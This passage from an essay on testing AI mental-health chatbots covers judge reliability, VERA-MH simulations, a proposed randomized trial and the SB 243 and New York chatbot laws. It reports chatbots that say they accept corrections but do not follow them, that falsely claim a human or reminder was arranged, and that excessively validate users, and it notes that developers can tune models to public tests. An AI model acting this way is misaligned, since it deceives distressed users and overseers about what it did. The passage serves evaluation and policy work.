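Software can check a word count or a server log, but a person or a model has to judge whether a reply responded to someone's fear of the police. Practising clinicians who used VERA-MH's rubric reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 with each other, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The model judges agreed with clinicians at least as closely. This level of agreement is good for such a difficult task, but judges still make errors, which matter most when failures are rare.

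If a judge mislabels uptake in 10% of the conversations with an acknowledgement, in either direction, the original model's gap would appear to be 37.8%, only slightly above the true 36%. The same error rate would matter more for a much better model that acknowledges 180 corrections and fails to follow only 4, for a true gap of 2%. The judge would catch 3.6 of these failures on average, but would also wrongly report 17.6 failures among the other 176 conversations. The gap would appear to be 10.6%, about five times the true figure. A person could correct this fairly easily by reading only the 21 or so conversations that the judge marked as failures.

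Simulated users are hard to make realistic. In early versions of VERA-MH, they wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues then instructed them to end the conversation when they expected nothing more useful from it, and many left in apparent frustration. This is more lifelike, but we can't tell from a model's imitation of frustration how frustrated a person would be. The researchers also say it is unclear what a realistic conversation should look like, since people talk to chatbots more directly than to therapists. Simulations are therefore better for finding out whether an assistant can fail in a certain way than for estimating how often it does.

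Real conversations would give a better estimate than tests of how often an assistant fails to do what it says. OpenAI distinguishes live measurements of how common a problem is among its users from its tests on difficult conversations, which it describes as closer to a "worst case". But live measurement means analysing conversations that may contain things people have told nobody else. A company could reduce the intrusion by having software count acknowledgements and failures without showing staff the text. Checking claimed actions would be even less intrusive, because the software only has to compare a statement such as "Reminder set" with the record of what happened.

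Cost is a weak objection to the simulated tests. Belli and colleagues estimate that a full VERA-MH evaluation of one provider cost around $220 in May 2026. Longer conversations would cost more, and Morrin points out that harmful spirals often involve hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin suggests running short tests routinely and checking them against occasional long ones.

Developers have an incentive to train their models for any public test. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time but uses the same 100 characters, so a developer could tune a model to them. An outside organisation could keep some characters and corrections secret and run the test itself.

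### A trial of the four assistants

All of these tests measure what the assistant does, not how it affects users. A gap of 36% might slightly irritate users, or it might lead some of them to give up on getting help. Morrin explains that transcripts can't settle this because two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least. Researchers have to study users as well as transcripts. Morrin suggests asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, how worked up they are and how strongly they want to continue, then finding out how they slept and what they did.

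To measure the effect of empty acknowledgement, researchers could randomly assign people to one of the four assistants described at the start, which are either warm or neutral and either responsive to corrections or not. Participants would be adults with an ordinary practical task, such as writing to a landlord or disputing a bill. They would use the assistant on five days over two weeks, and would begin by telling it how they wanted it to answer. All four assistants would give equally accurate information. The unresponsive ones would keep returning to long lists, and the warm ones would apologise and validate the user's annoyance.

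The researchers would measure how frustrated and how heard participants felt after each session, because the effect of an apology may change by the fifth failure. A day after the last session, they would ask participants whether they had sent the letter and whether they had looked for help elsewhere. A month later, they would measure wellbeing and trust in the assistant. They would choose one main outcome in advance, so that they couldn't pick whichever result looked best.

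D is the difference between the warm and neutral versions of the unresponsive assistant. A reasonable size to look for is 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the effect of validation on anger in Li and Shih's experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual two-sided 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392 people.

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Four groups of this size total 1,568 people, fewer than Kirk and colleagues enrolled.

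Researchers may also want to know whether warmth has a different effect when the assistant does change. For this they would subtract one difference from another:

[Y(warm, no change) − Y(neutral, no change)] − [Y(warm, change) − Y(neutral, change)].

This interaction contrast combines the random error of four averages instead of two, so each group has to be twice as large to detect a contrast of 0.2. The trial would need about 784 people per group, or 3,136 in total. If the researchers expected 20% to drop out, they would need to enrol 980 per group, or 3,920 in total. At $30 per participant, payments alone would total almost $118,000, which is a lot for a university department but little for a company with a billion users. Finding out whether lonely or distressed people react differently would require an even larger trial.

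Some participants will be distressed, and the trial must not make this worse. The unresponsive versions should ignore only harmless preferences about length and format, never a request for urgent help or a correction about medicine, money or safety. No version should say it has contacted someone when it hasn't. Every participant should have the same crisis safeguards and a visible way to reach staff.

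Researchers should tell people before they agree to take part that some versions of the assistant may not follow their instructions, even if participants can't know which version they will get. They should screen out anyone at current risk of suicide and help them get care. A clinician should be on call throughout, and an independent committee should be able to stop the trial if one group deteriorates. Participants should be able to leave without losing their payment, and afterwards should get an explanation and help with any unfinished task.

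If this trial caused no serious harm, a second one could recruit people already in treatment for depression or anxiety and involve their clinicians. Morrin also recommends supervised experiments on how chatbots end risky conversations. Researchers would need participants' explicit consent to link chat logs with health records, and would have to store names separately in a secure system that few people can access.

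### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Lawyers could argue over whether the law covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue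 for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York has had a similar law since November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human.

Words alone could satisfy much of what the two laws require. The referral is text, so a chatbot could meet that requirement by showing a crisis number once and then dropping the subject. Neither law requires the chatbot to respond to a user's reason for declining the referral, or the operator to find out whether anyone got help. Neither specifically forbids a chatbot from falsely saying that a human is taking over, although general laws against deceptive business practices might.

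The operator needs a system that detects suicidal messages, but such a system can fail. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, Moen (2026) cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

California's annual count of referrals will also be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that more users were in danger, that detection had improved, or that the chatbot had begun sending people to a crisis line for remarks about a bad day. Regulators would learn more if operators reported how often their chatbots responded to a user's reason for declining help and how often the chatbots falsely claimed to have contacted someone. Regulators would also have to ask what operators did with the results, since OpenAI had software that could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks but, as Adler found, no system for acting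 on it.
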